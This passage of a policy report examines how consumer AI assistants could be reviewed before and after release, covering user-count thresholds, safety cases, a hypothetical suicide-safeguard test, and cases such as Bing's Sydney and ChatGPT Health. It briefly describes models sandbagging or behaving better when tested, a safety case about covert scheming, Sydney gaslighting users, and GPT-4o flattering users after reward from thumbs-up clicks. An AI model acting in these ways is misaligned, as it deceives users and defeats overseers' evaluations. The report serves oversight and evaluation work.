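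| UK Online Safety Act | A significant change, at any size | Reassess the risk of illegal content | Nobody |
| China's generative AI rules | Ability to influence the public | Security assessment and registration | The internet regulator |
| China's draft companion rules | Launch, then 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Security assessment | The provincial regulator receives the report |
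| California SB 942 | More than 1 million monthly users | Label content and offer a detection tool | Nobody |

### Who counts as a user

Under all these laws, companies count their own users and have some room to choose what they count. PPC Land points out that the Commission publishes the DSA figures with a warning that it hasn't necessarily accepted the method used to calculate them. The DSA lets the Commission set a standard method but doesn't require it to.

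Whether a company passes the threshold can depend on how its users are counted. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. It argued that only people who saw other sellers' goods should count, which gave it about 30 million users and put it below the threshold. The Commission counted the whole audience, more than 83 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando couldn't show which of its users had seen only its own products.

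AI companies will similarly dispute which features count. ChatGPT's DSA figure includes someone who has it search for a train time, but not someone who only asks it for a poem. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 on the basis of 51.7 million users of Channels, its public broadcasting feature, and didn't count private messaging. Under a rule for AI, a company with 100 million users might say that only 40 million use the assistant, and that half of those use it only to summarise emails.

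Accurately counting people rather than accounts would also require companies to track users across devices, which would harm privacy. The DSA doesn't require this, so it allows some double counting. Companies will have an incentive to dispute their counts when crossing a threshold brings a large burden. Regulators could reduce that incentive by phasing duties in, for instance with a short review at 10 million users and a full one at 50 million.

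A law that counts each app's users separately can also miss a widely used model. Suppose 100 companies each run an app with 900,000 users on the same rented model. No app reaches a million users, but a flaw in the model could affect up to 90 million people. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no company in such a chain knows the whole system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model chooses the setting in which harm may occur, but often has less technical skill. A law could require the developer to collect user numbers from its business customers and add them up. The total would count some people more than once, but it would be accurate enough to show that the model needs a review. Each large app could also have its own review, covering the parts its maker added.

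### Reviewing a product before it grows

Under all these laws, a popular new product can pass the user threshold before anyone outside the company has reviewed it, unless everyone must undergo review at launch. Lawmakers could address this by using forecasts of user numbers, counting the developer's existing audience, or limiting growth.

A forecast of user numbers is the weakest of these on its own. Companies that want to avoid review will predict low numbers, and even honest forecasts can be badly wrong. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", its staff didn't expect anything like the response it got. A rule based on expected users might well have exempted ChatGPT as research.

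Using the developer's existing audience works much better for large companies. If a company already has 50 million users and offers them a new assistant, it can hardly claim that it didn't expect many people to use it. TikTok Lite and Grok both came under the DSA in this way. A rule could allow small pilots by counting only the people who are offered the feature, though a pilot offered to 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would still include 12 million people.

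This rule wouldn't have covered ChatGPT in 2022 either, because OpenAI had no mass audience then. For newcomers, the regulator could require a review to start well before the product reaches the threshold. If the threshold is *N* users, the audience grows by a fraction *g* each month and a review takes *t* months, the review has to start at:

starting point = *N* / (1 + *g*)ᵗ

By Similarweb's estimates, Claude's mobile app grew by about 27% a month in the year to August 2026. At that rate, a four-month review would have had to start at about 19 million users to finish before the app reached a threshold of 50 million. That is workable, and the company would have been large enough to pay for the review. ChatGPT grew from 1 million users to an estimated 100 million in about eight weeks. At a steady rate of growth, it would have gone from 19 million to 50 million in less than two weeks, which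 is too little time for a serious review.

For a product growing that fast, only a cap guarantees that the review comes first. At the threshold, the company would stop accepting new users and put them on a waiting list until the review was complete. This is technically simple for an online service, and Microsoft used a waiting list for its Bing chatbot in early 2023. A cap could badly hurt the company, though, because people who can't sign up may go to a competitor and stay there. An established rival that had already passed its review could take most of them. Lifting the cap automatically at a set deadline, unless the reviewer had found a serious problem, would limit that damage.

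A cap also makes forecasts more useful. Each company could declare how many users it expects and then have to stay within that number until a review is complete. The regulator wouldn't have to judge whether the forecast was honest, because a company that predicted 5 million users to avoid scrutiny would have to turn away new users once it reached that number. A company that expected 100 million would have good reason to request a review early.

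Companies could try to avoid a cap by splitting one product into several apps or moving users to a partner's version. Counting all the apps that share a model and an owner would prevent the crudest attempts. Moves to a partner's version are harder to address, because some partners are independent businesses with their own products.

A user cap can't work for downloadable models. Download counts are no substitute for user numbers, because one person may download a model to serve a million customers, and an automated program may download the same file a thousand times without anyone using it. The 10,000 business users in Annex XIII are registered users, and people who download a model may not need to register. A regulator can still count the users of a large app built on such a model and review that app. To review the model itself, the regulator has to act before the developer publishes it,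 when it has no users, so the law will need a different trigger, such as the amount of computation used to train the model.

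## What a review would examine

Whatever triggers a review, the reviewer works mostly from the developer's safety analysis, which begins with a description of the product and ends with the conditions for taking it off the market. Engineers have written such documents for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants for decades, and AI developers have begun to use the format.

This section illustrates the parts of a review with a hypothetical company that is about to release a conversational assistant to 50 million people, including teenagers aged 13 and over. The test results, failure rates and thresholds below are also invented.

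### The parts of a safety analysis

The developer first specifies the exact version of the model and of everything around it, and describes what the assistant can't do. If it can't call an ambulance, for example, its safeguards have to work by persuading the user or alerting somebody else.

The review would then examine the expected users and the misuse the developer can foresee. The company should say how many users it expects in each age group and language. It can easily predict, for example, that some children will lie about their age and that some adults will treat the assistant as a therapist, whatever the terms of service say.

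The developer then lists the hazards, meaning the ways the system could contribute to harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. Omitting a hazard is serious because nobody tests for one that isn't on the list. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises reviewers to work out for themselves how a system could cause harm, ideally before they read the developer's list.

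For each hazard, the developer reports what it tested, which safeguards it added and how often each safeguard fails. It uses these results to estimate the remaining risk, preferably as the number of people expected to be harmed. It also provides a monitoring plan that lists what it will count after release and who will review the figures. The developer commits to conditions for pausing or withdrawing the product. It should write these down before launch, because a company with 50 million users will be tempted to explain away bad figures.

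### Attacking a safety case

A safety analysis can contain all of this and still not show that the product is safe. A safety case adds the reasoning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A large claim, such as "the assistant is safe for teenagers", is broken into smaller claims until a test can show whether each one is true.

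This gives the reviewer specific points to challenge. A claim may be too vague to disprove, its evidence may be weak, or the evidence may be sound but support a different claim. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn part of the case. The developer has to answer each defeater or explain why it accepts the risk.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a safety case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, mostly working from published material.

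Many of the reviewers' objections concerned scope. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, or said whether the model included its tools and memory. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything or had written it as research.

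They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required stealth. Google DeepMind could answer that these were accidents and its case was about sabotage, but it hadn't clearly excluded accidents.

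Barrett and colleagues thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was less stealthy than the best humans on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would be less stealthy in real use. They also praised the case as unusually explicit. A vaguer document would have been harder to criticise, which is a good reason for a regulator to prescribe the format.

### A worked example: users in crisis

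One hazard for the hypothetical assistant is a poor response to someone who is thinking about suicide. "The assistant responds well to users in crisis" is too vague to test. A better claim would be:

*When a user shows explicit signs of planning suicide, the assistant gives a dangerous reply in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and this is true of users under 18 taken separately.*

A reply counts as dangerous if it describes methods, encourages the plan or discourages the user from seeking help. Lesser failures, such as missing a hint, would need their own claim with a looser limit. Other conditions would also need their own claims. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates products for children, has found chatbots missing signs of eating disorders and psychosis as well.

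Clinicians write the test scenarios, and software varies the user's age, language and wording. Some conversations have to be very long, and some have to spread the warning signs over several chats. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was still working to make its safeguards reliable in those situations.

By the rule of three, 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous reply would support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations produce one. But an assistant with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, five times better than the claim requires, would still have a 45% chance of giving at least one dangerous reply and failing the test. A larger test can allow a few failures and separate good products from bad ones more reliably.

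| Test conversations | Dangerous replies allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3% | 95% |

The company therefore runs 10,000 conversations with simulated adults and another 10,000 with simulated teenagers. A reviewer should check how much the conversations within each set differ. If the company wrote 200 scenarios for a set and reworded each one 50 times, and the assistant handles all versions of a scenario alike, that set has only 200 independent results. Even a perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%.

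Reading 10,000 long transcripts would take clinicians months, so another AI model would probably do the first marking. The reviewer then has to test that model. Giving it 300 replies that clinicians have already judged dangerous works much better than checking a random 1,000 of the replies it passed. If the model catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous replies. Finding no dangerous replies in the random 1,000 wouldn't be enough, because there could still be about 30 among 10,000, and the claim allows fewer than 10.

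**The safeguard.** In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Suppose the hypothetical company does the same. Its ordinary model gives a dangerous reply in 1 of 100 crisis conversations and its careful model in 1 of 10,000. The detector that chooses between them misses 1 crisis in 100. The overall rate is:

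0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

This calculation assumes that the conversations the detector misses are no harder than the rest. They may well be harder, since both the detector and the ordinary model could fail when a user only hints at a plan. If the ordinary model gives a dangerous reply in 1 of 10 of the missed conversations, the overall rate rises to 1.1 in 1,000 and the claim is false. So the reviewer should test the complete system and not just multiply the failure rates of its parts.

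The company also plans to alert parents. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that ChatGPT's parental notifications work only when a parent has created an account and linked it to the teenager's. If a fifth of the teenagers using the hypothetical assistant have a linked parent and the alert works 90% of the time, parents would be alerted in 18% of cases, and the company can't count the alert as protection in the rest.

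**The remaining risk.** If crises are as common as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, 75,000 of the 50 million users will show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If each of them has one such conversation, and 1 in 5,000 of those conversations produces a dangerous reply, they would receive about 15 dangerous replies a week. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, they would receive 75. Not everyone who gets such a reply will come to harm, but the company has to state these numbers and defend them.

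The company opens the product to 1.7 million people only after the assistant passes both tests and the parental alert works from start to finish on trial accounts. Over four weeks, those people would have about 10,000 crisis conversations, enough to repeat the test on real use with the same limit of four dangerous replies. If a tenth of the users are under 18 and crises are as common among them as among adults, only about 1,000 of the conversations would involve teenagers. To get equally good evidence for teenagers, the company would have to keep them at this stage for about 40 weeks or admit more of them.

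The company finds these conversations with its detector, so the results leave out any crisis the detector misses. Checking for missed crises requires a random sample of all users. To find 100 people in crisis, reviewers would have to examine a week of conversations from about 67,000 people, nearly all of whom were talking about something else. An automated check with a different detector would be less intrusive, but the two detectors might miss some of the same cases.

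After full release, reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen crisis conversations a week, with names removed. Five or more dangerous replies trigger a pause. If the true rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000, this rule will cause a false alarm about once every five years. If an update raises the rate to ten times the limit, the first week's sample has a 97% chance of triggering a pause. At twice the limit, detection would take about 19 weeks on average, so the company should also keep a running total.

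During a pause, the company would restore an earlier version or send every conversation that mentions distress to the careful model. Switching the assistant off would be a last resort, because some of those 75,000 people may be getting help from it. A single death should start an investigation, but with this many users it can't trigger a stop by itself.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Many outside assessors see only a product's answers. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers this way in two periods, one before launch. It judged the product an "unacceptable risk" (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Answers can show that a product fails, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe, and they may not show which safeguard failed.

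In the worked example, the reviewer would also want to switch the detector off to see how the ordinary model behaves without it, and so how much depends on the detector.

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user. It may also deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers may be able to detect either if they have access to the model's internals, meaning its weights and the activity inside the network as it answers, though the methods are still imperfect. Training records can show whether the company trained the model on the test conversations, in which case a good score means little.

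A reviewer should interview engineers as well as managers, because some of the claims are about people. Only the staff can say who receives an alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, whether that person is allowed to pause the product, and whether anyone objected to the launch.

A review would also examine data on real use. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for the number, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). To tell whether the company catches most dangerous users or hardly any, a reviewer would need to know how many conversations its systems flagged, how many of those were false alarms and how many real threats the systems missed. The reviewer could examine this data on the company's premises, so that no conversations leave the building.

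### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who sees more can conclude more. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this relationship explicit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, as they acknowledge.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | This system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
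| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals; samples of training and test logs; full safety cases; interviews across the company | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and decisions, with constant monitoring | The company has no major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
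| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027.

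A level 1 audit could check most of the test results in the worked example. It couldn't establish that the company will follow its own stopping rule, because a level 1 auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it behaves. A level 2 auditor could look at what the company did the last time the figures were bad.

The levels fit consumer harms less well in that Brundage and colleagues would give the auditor information about past incidents at level 2 but don't mention samples of users' conversations. Those samples matter more for these harms than the company's computing records do, and a regulator worried about mass use could add them at any level.

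### How safe is safe enough

The limit of 1 in 1,000 in the worked example is arbitrary. A reviewer can measure whether a product meets a limit, but not what the limit should be. For the most critical functions of an aircraft, such as flight control, the accepted limit is one failure in a billion hours. AI has no equivalent limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find that the EU, China and the US all regulate AI by its risks, but none has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

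Companies also avoid the question of what rate of inadequate responses is acceptable. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its update for sensitive conversations had cut that rate by 65–80%. This was a real improvement, and more than 170 mental health experts had helped with it, but a percentage reduction doesn't show whether the new rate is low enough.

The most practical alternative to a fixed limit is a comparison, such as requiring that the new assistant do no more harm than the old one. This suits a product with no natural standard of perfection. Its weakness, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that many of the systems and human practices used as baselines were never certified. The result also depends on which baseline the reviewer chooses. An assistant may respond worse than a trained counsellor but better than a search engine or no help at all, which is what many users would otherwise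 have at the time.

British safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that test, meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit wouldn't be enough if a cheap measure could reduce the risk further. Suppose the company could halve the dangerous replies by sending another 1% of conversations to a careful model that costs ten times as much to run. Its total running costs would rise by up to 9%, and if it chose not to do this, it would have to explain why that was too much.

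A regulator could combine these standards by setting a maximum rate for all products and asking for any further reduction that is worth the cost. A public body can choose that maximum more legitimately than a developer, or an auditor the developer pays, because the choice is about how much harm the public should accept in return for the benefits.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl want to separate that choice from the measurement. First, a public authority would set an acceptable failure rate, δ, and define the range of variations the system must handle, ε. For a car's camera, ε might include glare and scratches on the lens. For an assistant, it would include typing errors and rephrased requests. Levy and Perl cite research in which even trivial changes to a prompt's format switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

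The developer would then run a statistical test that needs no access to the model's internals. The test takes an input that the system classifies correctly, makes many random variations of it within ε, and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each variation. If those scores follow a bell curve, the test can estimate how often a variation would cause an error. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

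The estimates were within 1% of the true value on networks of about 300 artificial neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. The method is harder to apply to a conversational assistant. When researchers added typing errors to text for a language model, the scores often didn't follow a bell curve. The estimates were still accurate in the cases the researchers could check, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl report that substituting words with similar meanings usually avoids the problem.

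The test also needs a fixed set of possible answers, one of which is right. It therefore can't score a reply to a suicidal teenager, but it can score the worked example's detector, which only has to classify whether a conversation shows a crisis. Even for the detector, the test starts from inputs it already classifies correctly, so a detector that failed to identify a fifth of all crises could still score well if rewording didn't change its answers on the rest.

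The margin for sampling error can also be very large. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which is very cautious because it holds for almost any data. To bring the margin alone down to δ with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 1.5/δ² samples. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 1.5 million samples, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. For the aviation figure of one in a billion, which Levy and Perl use in their example of a car's automatic brakes, it is more than 10¹⁸ samples, which would take tens of thousands of years at a million tests a second.

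Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative, and that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks and lapses if real conditions move outside ε. The first stage is probably their more useful contribution for mass products. If an authority had to publish δ before anyone could certify an assistant, it would have to debate in public how many bad replies are too many.

### When an update should reopen the review

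An assistant can change several times between the review and the end of its first year. Even if the model stays the same, the company may rewrite its instructions, relax a filter, add a tool or change which conversations go to which model, so that the audit no longer describes what people are using. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They propose attaching explicit conditions to each audit finding, so that the finding lapses when a condition stops being true. They also note that there is no consensus on how large a change should require a new audit.

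The safety case itself offers a way to decide. A change should reopen whichever claims it could make false.

| Change to the hypothetical assistant | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A security fix that doesn't affect replies | Records it |
| New wording for crisis replies, or a new detector setting | Repeats the crisis tests before release |
| A new underlying model | Repeats the tests for every hazard and sends the reviewer the results |
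| Memory that lasts between conversations, or access for children under 13 | Reopens the whole analysis, because the list of hazards may be incomplete |
| An urgent fix for a dangerous fault | Releases it immediately and completes the tests within days |

Much of this could be fast, because software can repeat all 20,000 test conversations overnight once they are written and there is a reliable way to mark them. The reviewer would have to keep some of the conversations secret and replace them regularly, or the company would end up training its assistant to pass the test.

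The developer and reviewer could also agree in advance on a change plan that lists the kinds of updates the developer expects to make, the tests each must pass and the limits it may not exceed. Updates within the plan could go out without a new review. The plan should require the developer to compare each version with the one the reviewer examined. If it instead allowed each version to give dangerous replies 10% more often than the one before, seven updates could nearly double the rate.

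A company that rents its model has less control over it. Lee and colleagues warn that the supplier may change the model without notice, so that the product is no longer the one a reviewer approved. The company could insist on a fixed version in its contract, or at least on advance warning and time to repeat its tests.

Under its existing rules, OpenAI reassesses its reports on its most serious risks every six months, and revises them after a change in capabilities or a riskier integration, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Six months is a long time for a consumer product that changes every few weeks, so OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the revisions that follow particular changes.

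### What system cards leave out

A typical system card reports how often a model refuses forbidden requests, how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, how often it makes things up, and how it scores on tests of dangerous biological or hacking abilities. Ordinary users have started to get more attention. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests before release.

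A card usually doesn't translate test scores into effects on people. It normally omits how many users the company expects, how many of them are children, how many will get a bad reply in a week, and what number would make the company stop. It also describes the model more fully than the product, so it may leave out safeguards such as parental alerts. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that ChatGPT's alerts for teenagers at risk of suicide failed to reach parents in outside tests, a failure that no test of the model alone could have revealed.

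OpenAI's more formal risk process, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the risks classed as catastrophic under California's law and systemic under the EU's. Like California's law, it leaves out harm that builds up one conversation at a time, such as the 780 dangerous replies a year that the hypothetical assistant would give.

OpenAI accepts the principle of a safety case. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Both documents are mainly about what a powerful model might do if it escapes control or someone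 misuses it. To write a safety case for ordinary users, OpenAI would need to add an expected audience, a list of everyday hazards and a limit for each, and it already has better data for this than any outsider.

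## What testing before release has caught and missed

The public record of what testing before release finds is small and biased. A fault that reaches the public makes the news, but a company has little reason to mention one it fixed before release unless it wants to advertise its safety work. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds, but they help show which faults testers find and why they miss others.

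### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, traced the exchange to Microsoft's testing in India. According to another reply posted on the forum, the chatbot said it didn't learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior". Willison (2023) found the same arguing and gaslighting in the thread that made headlines three months later.

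Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023, and journalists and early users soon met the same hostility. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* explains that Microsoft then limited people to five chats a session and fifty a day because long conversations seemed to confuse the system.

Microsoft had tested the chatbot on real people, and the test had revealed the fault. The company had spent months trying to fix the behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft was tuning AI for months to fix disturbing responses* (2023). It told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, which may explain why it thought the complaints no longer applied.

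An outsider could probably have changed the outcome by asking for every complaint from the pilot and then having long, argumentative conversations with the version about to launch. If the new model had fixed the problem, an afternoon of these conversations would have supported Microsoft's case. If not, the company could have limited conversation length before launch instead of after.

It is less clear how much harm a reviewer would have prevented by finding Bing's fault before release. The best-known conversations alarmed people and embarrassed Microsoft, but there is little evidence of serious injury, and the waiting list kept the audience fairly small. The case is better evidence that a reviewer could have found the fault than that finding it was worth a long delay.

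### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

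OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to click thumbs-up when the model agrees with them. OpenAI had also made changes to memory and to how up to date the model was, and each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting the flattery.

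The company put the update through four kinds of check before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some said it felt slightly off |
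| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up rates, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI hadn't made any of that work part of the launch process. Managers approved the launch because the test results were good, despite a few experts' unease. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

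The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes one of the more disturbing exchanges, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger.

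The test sample was large enough to reveal the fault. If a model gives an objectionably flattering answer one time in 20, 100 test conversations have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one. A handful of people could have found the fault in a day if somebody had asked them to look for it.

The user trial is a problem for supporters of staged release, because it was a small stage and its results wrongly favored release. People enjoy flattery, at least at first. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's initial statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use changes over time. Making a stage larger helps only if it measures the harm, or something close to it. With the same measurements, a trial a thousand times larger would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

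An outside reviewer who listed hazards independently would very likely have included sycophancy, since researchers had been publishing on it for years. A reviewer who only read the expert testers' notes would have had a reason to ask for more tests. But OpenAI expected the change to GPT-4o to be "a fairly subtle update" and didn't announce it in advance. It was one of five major updates to the model in about a year, and a law that required review only for new products would not have covered it.

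Three days of real use revealed flattery that four kinds of check had missed, which is a fair point in favour of releasing first. But the problem surfaced that quickly partly because the flattery was so blatant that users mocked it in public. A milder version might have stayed in place for months.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when they are hard to quantify. It also planned an early trial for people who volunteered to give direct feedback. Nobody outside the company had to confirm that it did these things.

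### The first outside test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced on January 7 a part of ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and ask about them. Doctors at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent evaluation on February 23, less than seven weeks later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined triage, the process of deciding how urgently someone needs care.

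The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 variations of each of the 60 cases, changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 answers. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was. In half the cases, they accepted only one answer as correct.

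| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The headlines came from the last row. In 33 of 64 answers (52%), ChatGPT Health told a patient with an emergency to see a doctor in a day or two. Those 64 answers came from only four cases covering two conditions. It gave the less urgent advice in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such error in 128 answers. Across all 192 answers, the error rate was about a sixth.

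The cases were not a random sample of real emergencies, so neither figure is the error rate for emergencies in general. The asthma result is still valuable because the system's explanations mentioned an early sign of failing breathing but then gave reasons to discount it, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

The findings on suicide are at least as worrying. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show suicidal users a banner linking to a crisis line. In tests with one fictional patient who had suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to the same case, it appeared in none of the 16. Across 14 further versions of such cases, the banner appeared for only four, and it was more reliable for people who hadn't thought of a method than for those who had. A reviewer could have found this broken safeguard before launch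 by sending a few dozen messages.

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the system to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models and varied the format. On the four emergency cases, the models gave advice that was too relaxed 17% of the time under the original format. The rate was 50% when the cases read like a patient's message and the models could answer freely, and 21% when they had to answer the same messages with a letter.

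The 50% is less alarming than it looks because all of those answers told the patient to get seen the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so they counted as "within 24–48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to pick a letter and 100% when they could write freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so their work doesn't show that it is safe. But their results do mean that a regulator who set a pass mark of, say, 20% could pass or fail the same model by changing the answer format. A reviewer should use several formats and have doctors read the answers that count as failures. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI raised a related objection to the original study, arguing that single answers differ from real conversations.

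The tool's first audience was smaller than some coverage implied. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) put the tool's daily users at 40 million, but OpenAI had opened it only to a limited group with a waiting list. The figure more plausibly describes everyone who asked ChatGPT about health.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that a new model for free users was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI's monitoring software also flagged a possible factual problem in 71% fewer health answers than two months earlier. On July 23 the company began opening Health to American adults on its free and paid consumer plans (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). By then more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health.

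This sequence was unplanned, but it came close to what supporters of outside review want. A small group got the product, outsiders tested it and published their findings, OpenAI changed the model, and the mass release came five months after the study. But no one had to repeat the 960 questions on the new version before the July launch. Repeating them would take software a few hours, plus some of the doctors' time. OpenAI said that physicians had tested Health extensively, but it mentioned no outside evaluation.

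OpenAI also learned from the limited release that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated Health area, which triage tests couldn't have shown. The company therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with permission. A reviewer who had tested only the Health area in January would have missed the setting where most of these conversations took place.

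Later studies of ChatGPT had mixed results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough for 4 of 50 high-risk breathing problems. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The questions also differ from Mount Sinai's, so the result doesn't establish that the asthma fault is gone. *Large language models for late-life depression*, published in September, found a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 ChatGPT answers. Completeness is a demanding standard, but the banner failed in this same area.

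### Two smaller health chatbots

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, researchers set pass marks for a symptom checker before testing it on simulated patients, ahead of deployment. It met the mark for not sending people to care unnecessarily but failed both marks for avoiding advice that was too relaxed. The test caught these failures without putting real patients at risk.

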